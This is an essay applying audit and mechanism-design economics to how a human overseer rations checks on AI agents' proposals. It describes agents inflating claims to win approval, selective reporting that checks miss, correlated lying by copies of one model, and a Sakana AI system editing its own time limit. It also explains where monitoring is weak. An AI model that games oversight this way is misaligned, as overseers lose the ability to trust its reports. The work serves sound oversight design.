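# Allocating a human overseer's limited checks across many AI proposals

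## The problem of checking a few proposals among many

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. It might write and test code, search the scientific literature or plan an experiment. Organisations that use agents often have a person approve or reject the agents' proposals. One person can follow the work of one agent in detail, but nobody can do so for hundreds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes oversight at this scale as a question of which agents deserve scrutiny.

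Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, with tax returns, grant applications and emission permits in place of agents' proposals. An *overseer* decides which proposals to approve. Each *proposer* wants approval and knows more about its own proposal than the overseer does. The proposer makes a *claim* about the proposal's value or safety, which may be false. A *check*, also called an audit or inspection, reveals whether the claim is true. With *n* proposers, the overseer can give *m* approvals and make *k* checks, where *k* is well below *n*.

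Both limits show up in current practice, though not always together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents in several sessions at once, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Limited computing power and staff keep *m* small. A software team can accept every sound change to its code, so *m* constrains it less, but it runs short of *k*. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at the company rose 51 percent in a year, with AI agents behind more than 80 percent of the rise, while the share that reviewers reached within a day fell. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reported that by August 2026 reviewers in some large groups at Meta faced thousands of pending reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations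 to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at another large software company that summer. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56 percent said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said easier.

### What happens if the overseer believes every claim

Suppose an overseer has 100 proposals (*n*), 20 approvals (*m*) and 10 checks (*k*). Thirty of the proposals are sound, meaning she would want to approve them if she knew everything their proposers know. Each proposer scores its own proposal from 0 to 10. The overseer makes no checks, believes the scores and approves the 20 proposals with the highest scores.

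If every score were honest, all twenty approvals would go to sound proposals. But the proposer in twenty-first place can win approval by adding a point to its score. That pushes out another proposer, which can do the same, and the inflation stops only when every proposer claims a 10. The scores then no longer help the overseer, who has to pick twenty of the hundred proposals at random. On average, six of those will be sound and fourteen unsound.

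This outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. When the overseer picks at random, a proposer gains nothing by giving a more modest score, and the overseer gains nothing by studying scores that are all the same. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) makes the same observation about a regulator who gives carbon permits to firms that each want as many as possible. Without audits or some other tool, she cannot get useful information from any of them.

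The collapse depends on the assumption that each proposer wants approval regardless of its proposal's merit. A proposer that wanted approval only for sound proposals would have no reason to inflate its score, so the score would be informative. The pessimistic assumption is safe enough for firms seeking permits, but I think it needs a case-by-case argument when the proposers are AI agents.

### What makes checks scarce

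The limit of 10 checks in the example can represent different kinds of shortage. In the older economic models, each check has a price. Brzustowski and Erlanson trace this approach, called costly state verification, to work by Townsend in 1979. The overseer may check all 100 proposals if she is willing to pay, and she stops when the next check would cost more than it is worth. She can also buy extra checks when a batch looks suspicious.

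Brzustowski and Erlanson study a hard cap instead. Their regulator has a fixed number of auditors and limited time, so she can run up to *k* audits at no extra cost but cannot buy more before the decision is due. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, beyond which the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Adding reviewers lets the organisation pay for more checks, but only over months. Brzustowski and Erlanson prove that the version of the problem with a cap and the version with a price per audit coincide as the number of agents grows. Roughly, when there are very many claims, the share that a given rule sends to audit hardly varies, so being able to buy a few more audits at the last minute is worth little.

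Attention is harder to count than checks, since ten hours of reading can go into ten one-hour checks or a hundred six-minute glances. Under a cap on checks, each proposal is either verified or not, whereas an overseer with a cap on attention can partly verify all of them. Many reviewers seem to do this. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35 percent of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and one interviewee said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code). Whether such light reading is sensible depends on how much can be found in six minutes. If a flaw takes forty minutes to find, a hundred six-minute glances will miss it. Economists study this choice under the name *rational inattention*, in which a person decides how much to learn by weighing the benefit of better decisions against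 the attention they require.

Whatever form the limit takes, an overseer with 20 approvals and 10 checks must approve at least 10 proposals without verifying them if she uses all 20 approvals. Software projects already approve work this way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merges 34.5 percent of agent-written pull requests with no human review, compared with 30.5 percent of human-written ones. The gap is small, so projects are extending an old practice to agents' work.

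### Catching bad proposals and discouraging false claims

A check can serve two purposes. The obvious one is to detect a bad proposal before the overseer approves it. Suppose everyone in the example claims 10. The overseer draws twenty proposals at random, checks ten of them and replaces the failures with unchecked proposals from the remaining eighty. About seven of the ten fail. Their replacements are no better than a random draw, so about two of the seven are sound. She ends up approving roughly eight sound proposals, compared with six without checks.

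More generally, if a share *p* of the proposals is sound, each check raises the expected number of sound approvals by about *p*(1 − *p*), which is the chance that the check exposes a bad proposal times the chance that the replacement is sound. With *p* = 0.3, that is 0.21. She would need about 65 checks to fill all twenty places with verified proposals, but she has ten.

Much work on AI output deals only with detection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI-generated solutions to research problems that arrive faster than experts can read them. Its automated filter rejects as many invalid solutions as it can while wrongly rejecting no more than about 5 percent of the valid ones. On one mathematics benchmark, the filter removed 52 percent of the invalid candidates that a person would otherwise have had to read, and on another it removed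 34 percent. This saves experts time, but the filter acts on candidates that already exist, and the measured saving does not depend on the filter having changed how any of them were written.

Deterrence works earlier, before a false claim is made. A proposer no longer gains by making a false claim if it is likely enough to be checked and the penalty for exposure is large enough. The exact threshold depends on the value of approval and the size of the penalty. Proposers with unsound proposals then give them low scores. In the example, if deterrence works perfectly, thirty high scores remain and all of them are true. The overseer then fills all twenty places with sound proposals, although she has verified only ten, whereas detection alone raised the number of sound proposals from six to eight.

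Counting the false claims that checks expose is a poor measure of oversight, because checks find nothing when deterrence works. A month with no exposed false claims might mean that proposers have become honest, or that the reviewer has stopped looking properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known-bad proposals in the queue, which at least shows whether the reviewer would notice one.

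### Commitment, penalties and incentive compatibility

The overseer's plan for which proposals to check, given the claims she receives, is her *checking rule*. A rule is *incentive compatible* if no proposer gains by making a false claim under it. If such a rule works and every claim is true, the overseer knows that her checks will find nothing, and she has other things to do. But if she skips them, and proposers can see that she will, the scores go back to 10. She therefore needs *commitment*, the ability to announce a rule and follow it even when checking no longer seems worthwhile. A tax authority gets this from statutes and fixed procedures. A manager reviewing agent output may have only her own resolve, although software that selects proposals at random and withholds approval until somebody has checked them would hold her to the rule more reliably.

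The best rule that Brzustowski and Erlanson find for their regulator shows how much a promise may have to cover. A firm that asks for less than a cutoff is not audited and receives the cutoff amount, which is more than it asked for. A firm that asks for more enters a pool, from which the regulator audits up to *k* firms at random. An audited firm gets exactly what it asked for if it told the truth and nothing if it lied. A firm in the pool that is not audited gets less than it asked for.

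The regulator will find that last provision hard to keep. Because the rule makes every firm honest, she knows that the unaudited firm told the truth, so she would prefer to give it the full amount. But if firms expected her to relent, they would again be tempted to make large false requests. She therefore has to commit to her approvals as well as her checks.

The basic amount for modest requests serves a purpose that also matters when an overseer can only approve or reject proposals. Suppose a proposer has an unsound proposal. The overseer will reject it if the proposer admits that it is unsound, or if the proposer claims 10 and a check exposes the claim. The proposer loses nothing by claiming 10, and unless a check is certain, the proposal might be approved. Rejection alone therefore cannot deter the proposers whom the overseer most wants to deter. To deter them, she can either give modest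 claims some chance of approval, which is roughly what the basic amount does for the firms, or impose a *penalty*, meaning a loss beyond the loss of the approval.

### What an AI proposer stands to lose

A tax authority can fine people, but it is less clear what an overseer can take from an AI agent, or whether the agent would be motivated to avoid the loss.

She might stop sending the agent work. The company that sells it would notice and would then have a reason to train it to make accurate claims. But the agent itself may keep no memory between sessions, in which case losing future work changes which agents are used without changing how any of them behaves. This selection can be valuable, but it does not discourage a false claim in advance.

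Training comes closer to a penalty in the economist's sense. Suppose the developer rewards an agent when its proposals win approval and deducts reward when a check exposes a false claim. A tendency to overclaim will grow if overclaiming earns more reward on average than honesty does, and shrink if it earns less. The agent need not fear or want anything for this to happen. The probability of a check and the size of the deduction matter just as they would to an applicant weighing the expected gain from a false claim. But an applicant can respond to an announcement, while training works through many repetitions, most of which happen before the agent meets this particular overseer. Training also reinforces whatever passes the checks, including the kinds of false claims that the checks miss.

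Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, would reject most of the analogy with applicants. Mo argues that agents have no careers, reputations or incentives, that nobody can meaningfully sanction them, and that science should rely instead on automatic records of what an agent did. This seems right about careers and reputations but goes too far about incentives, since an agent that has learned to produce whatever wins approval behaves, for the overseer's purposes, much like an applicant who wants approval. Still, an economist can assume that taxpayers like to keep their money, while Mo's objection rightly implies that an overseer needs evidence before concluding that a given agent slants its claims to win approval.

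Many false claims will have no motive. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats failures such as misreading what the user meant, making wrong assumptions and losing context as an ordinary part of how agents work. Some cases are hard to classify. The paper recounts how an automated research system from Sakana AI, when its experiments ran over a time limit, tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This was hardly an accident, but it does not show an intention to deceive either.

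Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because a proposer that believes its claim doesn't know the claim is unsound. Suppose that of the 70 unsound proposals in the example, 40 come from proposers that know they are unsound and 30 from proposers that are mistaken. Perfect deterrence gives the 40 low scores, which leaves sixty proposals with high scores, only half of them sound. If the overseer approves twenty of these, ten will be sound on average, or between twelve and thirteen if she also uses her ten checks to weed out failures. Without the honest mistakes, all twenty would be sound.

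A check also doesn't show the overseer whether a false claim was mistaken or dishonest. If she punishes every false claim, she punishes honest mistakes too, and a proposer that is fairly confident in a sound proposal may start to understate its merits to be safe. Punishing errors may do some good when the proposer is an AI, since training on exposed errors can teach it to recognise where it tends to be wrong. But that improvement comes from better knowledge, and it depends on the checks finding the errors.

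## How random checks deter false claims

A proposer with an unsound proposal can admit that it is unsound and win nothing, or claim a 10 and hope that nobody looks. Suppose the false claim is worth *g* to the proposer if it passes and costs the proposer *L*, the penalty, if a check exposes it. The overseer checks the proposal with probability *p*, and a check detects the false claim with probability *d*. The proposer therefore loses *L* with probability *pd* and gains *g* the rest of the time. On average a false claim earns

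(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *L*.

Admitting the truth earns zero. Lying stops paying once the expression above is zero or less, which rearranges to

*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the *deterrence threshold*. When checks catch every false claim (*d* = 1), it is the lowest probability of a check at which a false claim has no expected gain. If approval is worth 1 and the penalty is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. A false claim then yields an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 with a 10 percent chance of a check, and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 with a 30 percent chance.

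Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, make the same comparison for people who claim benefits or apply for loans, citing two real penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, which puts the threshold between 10 and 20 percent in the paper's model. Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, the threshold is 5/105, or just under 5 percent.

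If rejection is the only consequence of being caught, *L* is zero and the threshold is 1, so checks deter lying only if they are certain to happen and never miss a false claim. The threshold falls if honest proposers earn something they would risk losing by lying. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, a modest claim is worth 1 to the proposer, an ambitious claim is worth 2, and exposure reduces the payoff by 4 in total. A liar gains only 1 over the modest claim, so a 25 percent chance of an audit is enough to deter the lie. If the modest claim were worth nothing, the chance would have to be 50 percent. An overseer who can impose no penalty could approve, say, 30 percent of the proposals whose proposers admit a weakness, but she would still need *pd* to reach 0.7.

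At exactly the threshold, a proposer does equally well by lying and by telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that agents in this position do whatever is worst for the overseer, so she has to check slightly more often than the formula requires.

### Where ten checks do the most good

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, if the overseer draws her ten checks at random from all 100 proposals, *p* is 0.1, half of what she needs. If she first shortlists the twenty proposals she means to approve and draws the ten checks from those, *p* is 0.5. A proposer whose unsound proposal reaches the shortlist then has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and one whose unsound proposal doesn't reach it gets nothing, so no proposer gains by making a false claim.

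Spreading the checks at random over all 100 proposals wastes some on proposals that would not have won anyway. It still deters some false claims if the penalty falls on every liar she exposes, including those she would have turned down anyway. As more proposers claim a 10, each has a smaller chance of one of the twenty places, while its chance of a penalty stays at 10 percent. With perfect checks, lying stops being worthwhile once about 17 of the 70 unsound proposers are doing it. The checks remove about two of them, leaving roughly 45 proposals to compete for twenty places. An unsound proposer who lies then has a 0.9 × 20/45 = 0.4 chance of approval, which equals its expected penalty of 0.1 × 4. About thirteen of the twenty approvals go to sound proposals, compared with all twenty when she checks the shortlist.

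For a shortlist of *m* proposals, she needs *m* × *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*)) checks. In the example, that is four if the checks are perfect. The other six give her a margin in case she has underestimated the value of approval or overestimated the penalty, and they also catch honest mistakes.

The number of proposals submitted is absent from this formula only because approvals are scarce. A software team that accepts every sound change has no shortlist, so the number submitted matters. If a hundred changes are all submitted as ready, ten checks give *p* = 0.1, and the team would need a penalty of at least 9 to deter false claims.

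The overseer also has to consider which false claims are most attractive. In Das and colleagues' model, everyone who lies chooses the claim with the highest expected payoff after allowing for audits. If she checks only the 10s, unsound proposals will arrive with 9s. But she can check lower scores less often because they win less. Suppose a 10 wins a full trial worth 1 and an 8 wins a pilot worth 0.5. With a penalty of 4, to deter false claims she has to check the 10s with probability 0.2 and the 8s with probability 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11.

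### Why random selection saves checks

One way to keep claims honest is to verify every claim that a liar might want to make. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, starts with rules roughly like this. In his model, a borrower knows how well her project did, but a lender can find out only through a costly audit that never errs. If they must agree in advance on exactly which outcomes trigger an audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender audits her only if she says she cannot pay.

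Townsend then showed that both sides can do better with random audits. Under the fixed rule, a borrower who has the money but says she can't pay is certain to be caught and left with nothing. That is much worse for her than paying what she owes, so the threat is stronger than it needs to be. The lender can audit these claims a little less often and the borrower will still tell the truth, so they save part of the auditing cost. Townsend called this a major criticism of the fixed rules that take up most of his paper.

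In the running example, a liar loses 4 for certain if the overseer checks all twenty shortlisted proposals. If she checks four at random, she makes sixteen fewer checks, and a liar still only breaks even on average. The selection has to be unpredictable, because if she always checked the first four in the queue, the other sixteen proposers could lie safely.

By the same reasoning, the threshold is 0.01 when *L* = 99, so one check in every five batches of twenty would be enough. Townsend noted that if punishment can be arbitrarily severe, the probability of an audit can be close to zero. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, rule this out by assuming that a tax collector can take no more than everything a person has. They point out that the law limits what a manager can do to subordinates and does not allow torture.

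Their collector chooses a tax for each level of reported wealth, a probability of auditing each report, and what to take from a person after an audit. In one example, half the population has wealth 1, a quarter has 2 and a quarter has 3. An audit costs the collector 1. The scheme that raises the most money net of audits works out as follows:

| Reported wealth | Tax without an audit | Probability of an audit | Total taken from an honest person after an audit |
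|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | no audit |

A person with wealth 3 who tells the truth keeps 0.8. If he reports 2, he keeps 1 with probability 0.8 and loses everything otherwise, which also averages 0.8. If he reports 1, he keeps 2 with probability 0.4, which again averages 0.8. The collector has set each audit probability just high enough to remove the gain from lying. She nets 1.10 per person on average, compared with at most 1.00 if she had to audit each kind of report either always or never.

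The tax collector audits low reports most often because taxpayers gain by understating their wealth. Proposers gain by overstating, so an overseer should check high claims most often.

More surprisingly, the zero in the table means that an honest person with wealth 2 gets all his tax back if the collector audits him. Border and Sobel prove that under an efficient scheme, honest people never do worse after an audit, and often do better. The collector can raise the initial tax and give honest people a larger rebate when they are audited, so that they pay the same on average. A liar pays the higher tax when he escapes an audit and never receives the rebate, so lying becomes less attractive without any more audits.

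This result does not depend on the assumption, made in most of the paper, that people are indifferent to risk. For taxpayers who dislike risk, Border and Sobel cite Mookherjee and Png, who find that under very general conditions the best policy also includes random audits and rewards for people found to have told the truth. In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) find that the collector should refund unaudited people only once refunds to audited people have reached their upper limit, because a liar can collect a refund that requires no audit.

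An overseer of AI agents could likewise give more to proposals she has verified. Suppose she checks half of her shortlist, runs the unchecked proposals at half scale, worth 0.5 to a proposer, and gives those that pass a check extra resources, worth 1.5. A sound proposal still earns 1 on average. An unsound one can now gain only 0.5, so the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. The drawback is that sound proposals she doesn't happen to check run at half scale. The regulator in Brzustowski and Erlanson's permit problem accepts a similar drawback when she gives unaudited firms less than they asked for.

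### Checks that make mistakes

Townsend, like Border and Sobel, assumes that an audit always discovers the truth. But a reviewer of AI-written code or research will often miss things, so the quality of the checks matters as much as their number.

With ten checks over a shortlist of twenty, the overseer can deter false claims only if *d*, the chance that a check catches a false claim, is at least 0.4. If *d* is 0.3, she needs fourteen checks. If *d* is below 0.2, an AI would still expect to gain by lying even if she checked every proposal on the list, so she has to improve the checks or raise the penalty.

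*d* also varies between kinds of false claim. A reviewer who reruns an experiment will probably notice an invented result, but may not notice that the agent tried twelve versions of the experiment and reported the best. Each kind of false claim therefore has its own threshold, and a rule can deter invented results completely without reducing the incentive to report selectively.

The overseer can also wrongly reject a sound proposal when she checks it. Let *f* be the probability of this error, and suppose she cannot tell that she has made it, so she penalizes the proposer. If she checks just often enough to deter lying, a sound proposer loses a share *f*/*d* of the value of approval on average. The size of the penalty does not change this loss, because a larger penalty lets her check proportionally less often. With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the loss is one eighth. If she checks half the shortlist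 when a quarter would be enough, the loss doubles to a quarter of the value of approval. Extra checks therefore harm honest proposers unless the overseer can correct her own mistakes.

### How many checks to have ready

An overseer with twenty approvals to give knows how long her shortlist will be, but a software team that accepts every sound proposal has to set aside reviewing time each week before it knows how many high claims will arrive.

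In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) studies this problem for a tax office that audits only suspicious returns, those reporting a low income. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the office needs an audit probability equal to the tax a cheat would save divided by the sum of that saving and the fine, which is again *g*/(*g* + *L*). The probability is lower for taxpayers who dislike risk.

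In Yim's numerical example, there are six taxpayers and the tax office wants a cheat to face a 55 percent chance of an audit. If the office tosses a weighted coin for each suspicious return, it needs the capacity for six audits, because all six returns might be suspicious and all six coins might come up for an audit. If it audits 55 percent of the suspicious returns, it needs the capacity for four. Under Yim's proposal, it needs the capacity for only two, because it audits every suspicious return if there are one or two and picks two at random if there are more.

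The smaller capacity works because a cheat does not know how many other returns are suspicious. If at most one other is, he is certain to be audited. If all six returns are suspicious, his chance of an audit is only one in three. His average chance across the possibilities is 55 percent.

With many taxpayers, the audit capacity a tax office needs approaches the target audit probability times the expected number of suspicious returns. If 100 code changes arrive in a week and about 30 come with a claim that they are ready, checking each claim with probability 0.2 takes about six checks. A team that always checked a fixed 20 percent of claims would have to keep time free for 20 checks, in case all 100 changes came with the claim.

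Yim assumes that each taxpayer decides independently whether to cheat, but copies of one AI model may well make the same choice in the same situation. If one copy claims that an unsound change is ready, the other copies with unsound changes probably do so too, so lies are most likely in the week when the most changes are claimed to be ready. If the copies claim that all 100 changes are ready, six checks give each change a 6 percent chance of being checked. A reserve of twenty checks therefore looks less wasteful for a team that relies on copies of a single model.

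### An experiment with road builders

The theory assumes that people respond to the probability of an audit. Olken (2007) tested this in *Monitoring Corruption*, using 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800 each. Such projects normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. After the villages received their grants but before they began building, Olken's staff told 283 of them that the audit agency would certainly audit their project. The auditors would also read out their findings at an open village meeting. The subdistricts that got the warning were chosen at random, and the other 325 villages kept the usual 4 percent chance.

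To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken could then compare what a road had probably cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost in construction without any theft.

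In the villages without the warning, 27.7 percent of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in the villages with it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if audits had no effect. When Olken included the culverts, retaining walls and other works that went with the roads, the gap was slightly larger and the evidence stronger. One of his analyses of the roads alone gives a smaller reduction, of 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

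The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Auditors had already visited some villages during construction, but missing spending was no lower there than in villages that had only received the warning. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from deterrence rather than from anything the auditors corrected.

Still, raising the audit probability from 4 percent to 100 percent removed only about 30 percent of the missing money. Since *p* was already at its maximum, the weak deterrence must be due to *d* or *L*, and Olken has evidence on both. The auditors reported something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but they mostly found breaches of procedure, such as an improper spending ledger or a purchase without proper tenders, which rarely proved theft. Prosecutions were also rare, so the main penalties were embarrassment and the risk of losing an election.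 For village heads who faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates imply that making an audit certain would cut missing spending to about 6 percent.

The warning also increased the number of project officials' relatives who got jobs. The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site, but not the workers' family ties. Olken reads this as a hint that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, though he allows that they may have trusted their relatives to work harder. This gives an overseer a reason to look occasionally at things her usual check leaves out.

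Olken also tried getting more villagers to watch the project. His staff sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. On average, this had little effect on missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in watching, but not missing materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost.

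### From village officials to AI agents

Olken's officials learned about the audit in advance and could change their plans before they bought any gravel. An AI agent might respond similarly to a warning in its instructions, or not at all. The road experiment can't settle this, but an overseer could test it with a similar design. She would give many agents similar tasks, tell a random half that she will check every claim, and verify all the claims in both halves by a method that doesn't depend on the usual check. If both halves make false claims equally often, announcing her checking rule isn't deterring false claims, although the checks may still be worth making because they catch bad proposals.

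When training shapes an agent's claims, the threshold applies first to the checks made during training. Suppose a developer gave a reward of 1 for approval and a deduction of 4 for exposure, and its checks exposed half of all false claims about software but only a tenth of those about biology. Training would then have discouraged false claims about software but encouraged them about biology. An overseer in a biology laboratory who now checks half of her shortlist is well above the threshold, but she can only catch false claims, not deter them, unless her results feed back into training or the agent adjusts to her rule on its own.

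Border and Sobel's tax collector cannot take more than the taxpayer owns, but a developer faces no such limit on the deduction for a false claim. Even so, a moderate deduction with more frequent checks would probably deter false claims more reliably than an enormous deduction with very rare checks. A taxpayer can take into account a fine he has never paid, whereas training changes an agent only through outcomes that actually occur. With one check in a hundred, 99 out of a hundred false claims are rewarded, so the agent may go a long time without a penalty even if the average penalty is right. More frequent checks would, however, give up much of the reduction in checking that makes random checks attractive.

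## Choosing one proposal when each check has a price

An overseer who can't penalize a false claim can deter it only if she is certain to check it. That would take twenty checks if she had twenty approvals to give, but with only one approval she needs at most one check, and often none. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best rule for this case. Their overseer has one thing to award, such as a grant or a job, that every proposer wants. She can't charge or fine anyone, but she can pay for a check that reveals exactly what a proposal is worth to her. A team that will build only one of several designs by AI agents is in roughly this position, since each check takes engineers' time.

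### Searching when nobody makes claims

Suppose first that the proposers say nothing, so the overseer can learn about a proposal only by checking it. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes this kind of search using closed boxes. Each box holds a reward of unknown size and costs something to open. The searcher knows how likely each possible reward is in each box, opens boxes one at a time, and keeps the best reward she has found when she stops.

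Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, *z*. If the searcher already had a reward of *z* in hand, she would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. When opening takes no time, *z* solves

*c* = E max(*x* − *z*, 0),

where *x* is the reward in the box, *c* is the cost of opening it and E means the average over everything that might happen. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she has found a reward larger than every reservation price that remains.

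This can put the boxes in a surprising order. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. After costs and delays, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. If omega fails, the department can still turn to alpha. Because the searcher can always put a disappointing box aside, only the chance of a very good reward affects a box's place in the order.

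Suppose two proposals are each equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1, and each check has a price of 0.08. The reservation price is then 0.6. The overseer checks one proposal and approves it if it is worth more than 0.6. Otherwise, she checks the other and approves the better of the two. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) gives a formula for her average payoff, which here is 0.528 after subtracting the price of her checks. She would average 0.5 by approving either proposal without checking, so this procedure gains her only 0.028.

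Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it, but an overseer can approve a proposal without reading it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) adds this option and finds that it can change both the order of inspection and the stopping rule. With the two proposals above, the overseer should approve the second unread if the first turns out to be worth less than 0.4, which raises her average payoff to 0.549. But the option makes larger problems much harder. According to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), the best order for two boxes can depend on what the searcher found in a third, so no simple ranking is always best. She can still get at least half of the best possible payoff by either following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest average unopened, whichever is better.

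### The favored-agent mechanism

Claims make the overseer's problem simpler, provided she can keep them honest. In the model of Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, each proposer knows what its own proposal is worth to her, and the values are independent of one another. Call a proposer's claimed value minus the cost of checking it the *net claim*. The best rule, which the paper calls a favored-agent mechanism, works as follows:

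1. Before hearing any claims, the overseer chooses one favored proposer and a threshold.
2. If no other proposer's net claim exceeds the threshold, she approves the favored proposer's proposal without a check.
3. If at least one other net claim exceeds the threshold, she checks the proposer with the highest net claim, who may be the favored one. She approves the proposal if the claim is true and gives the approval to somebody else if it is false.

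Suppose the overseer favors proposer A over proposer B and sets the threshold at 0.32. If each check has a price of 0.08, B has to claim more than 0.4 to be considered. If B claims 0.35, she approves A's proposal without checking it. If B claims 0.7 and A claims 0.5, she checks B. If B claims 0.7 and A claims 0.9, she checks A.

B can't gain by exaggerating, because B never wins without passing a check. A wins without one only when B's claim is low, and then A wins whatever it claims. When B's claim is high, A also has to pass a check to win. Understating doesn't help either of them, because it can only make them lose the top place.

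One check is enough because the overseer expects it to confirm the highest claim. Once it does, she has no reason to check the others, since those AIs claimed less and had no incentive to understate the value of their proposals.

Honesty remains a best response even for a proposer that has seen everyone else's claims, which is useful if AI agents can read each other's submissions. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) show in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that any rule that makes honesty a best response on average can be replaced by one with the same expected checking costs that makes honesty a best response whatever the others claim.

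The weak point is that some proposers have no reason to be honest. If B's proposal is worth 0.3, B gets nothing whether it says so or claims 1. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that indifferent proposers tell the truth, whereas Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever is worst for the overseer. If B claims 1 whenever its value is below 0.4, the overseer wastes a check each time, and her average payoff falls from 0.608 to 0.576. With many proposers, she might use her check on a liar and then miss a good proposal. Even a small penalty for lying would give B a reason to be honest. Without a penalty, the overseer could respond to a lie by choosing another proposer at random, checking it, and approving its proposal only if its claim is true. An honest proposer with a low value would then sometimes win when another proposer lied.

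### Where to set the threshold

To find the threshold, suppose the best net claim among the other proposers is *v*. The overseer can approve the favored proposal unchecked, which is worth E(*t*) on average, where *t* is its unknown value. Or she can ask the favored proposer for a claim and check whoever has the higher net claim, which is worth E max(*t* − *c*, *v*). Let *t\** be the number that makes these two options equal when *v* = *t\** − *c*. Then

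E(*t*) = E max(*t*, *t\**) − *c*,

and the threshold is *t\** − *c*. Put another way, *t\** is the level at which the average shortfall, counting any value above *t\** as a shortfall of zero, is equal to the price of a check.

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is *t\**²/2. Setting this equal to 0.08 gives *t\** = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.32. With probability 0.4, B's value is below 0.4, and the overseer approves A's proposal unchecked for an average of 0.5. With probability 0.6, she pays for a check and approves the better proposal, which is worth 0.76 on average, or 0.68 after subtracting the price of the check. Her overall average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.608.

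| How the overseer chooses between the two proposals | Average payoff after checks |
|---|---|
| Approves one blind | 0.500 |
| Follows Weitzman's rule, with no claims | 0.528 |
| Searches with no claims but may approve unread | 0.549 |
| Always checks the higher claim | 0.587 |
| Uses the favored-agent mechanism | 0.608 |
| Knows both values for free | 0.667 |

Most of the improvement over search comes from the claims, which she uses to decide where to use her one check. The threshold adds another 0.02 because she skips the check when there is little to gain from B.

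The best proposer to favor is the one with the highest *t\** − *c*. If the overseer can also keep the status quo, she treats it as another candidate, with a known value and no checking cost. In the example, the status quo becomes the default once it is worth more than 0.32. If it is worth 0.45, she should reject both proposals unless one has a claimed value above 0.53 and passes a check. Approving a proposal unchecked would bring her 0.5 on average, but defaulting to the status quo is better because it needs no check and she can still check a promising claim.

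Penalties reduce the number of checks. If a liar who is caught loses the approval and also pays a fine of four times the approval's value, the overseer needs to make each check in step 3 with probability only 1/5, the same probability that deters lying under random audits. Ben-Porath and his co-authors show that she should then set the threshold as if a check cost 0.08/5 = 0.016. In the two-proposer example, her average payoff rises to 0.653, close to what she would get if she knew both values for free.

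### The reward for being hard to check

A proposer is more likely to be the favored one if its proposals are better on average, vary less, or cost more to check. Suppose C's values are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, while A's are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They have the same average, but C's threshold is 0.45 and A's is 0.32. The overseer should therefore favor C and direct scrutiny to A, since approving C's proposal unchecked can't go as badly wrong. Weitzman's searcher would also open A's box first, because only A might have something worth more than 0.75.

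The favored proposer can still lose. In one of the paper's examples, the first proposer is very costly to check and worth 1 on average. The second is almost free to check, and its value is spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.99. The overseer favors the first, but it wins only slightly more than 1 percent of the time because the second nearly always clears the threshold. Still, a proposer never does worse by being favored than it would if the overseer favored another.

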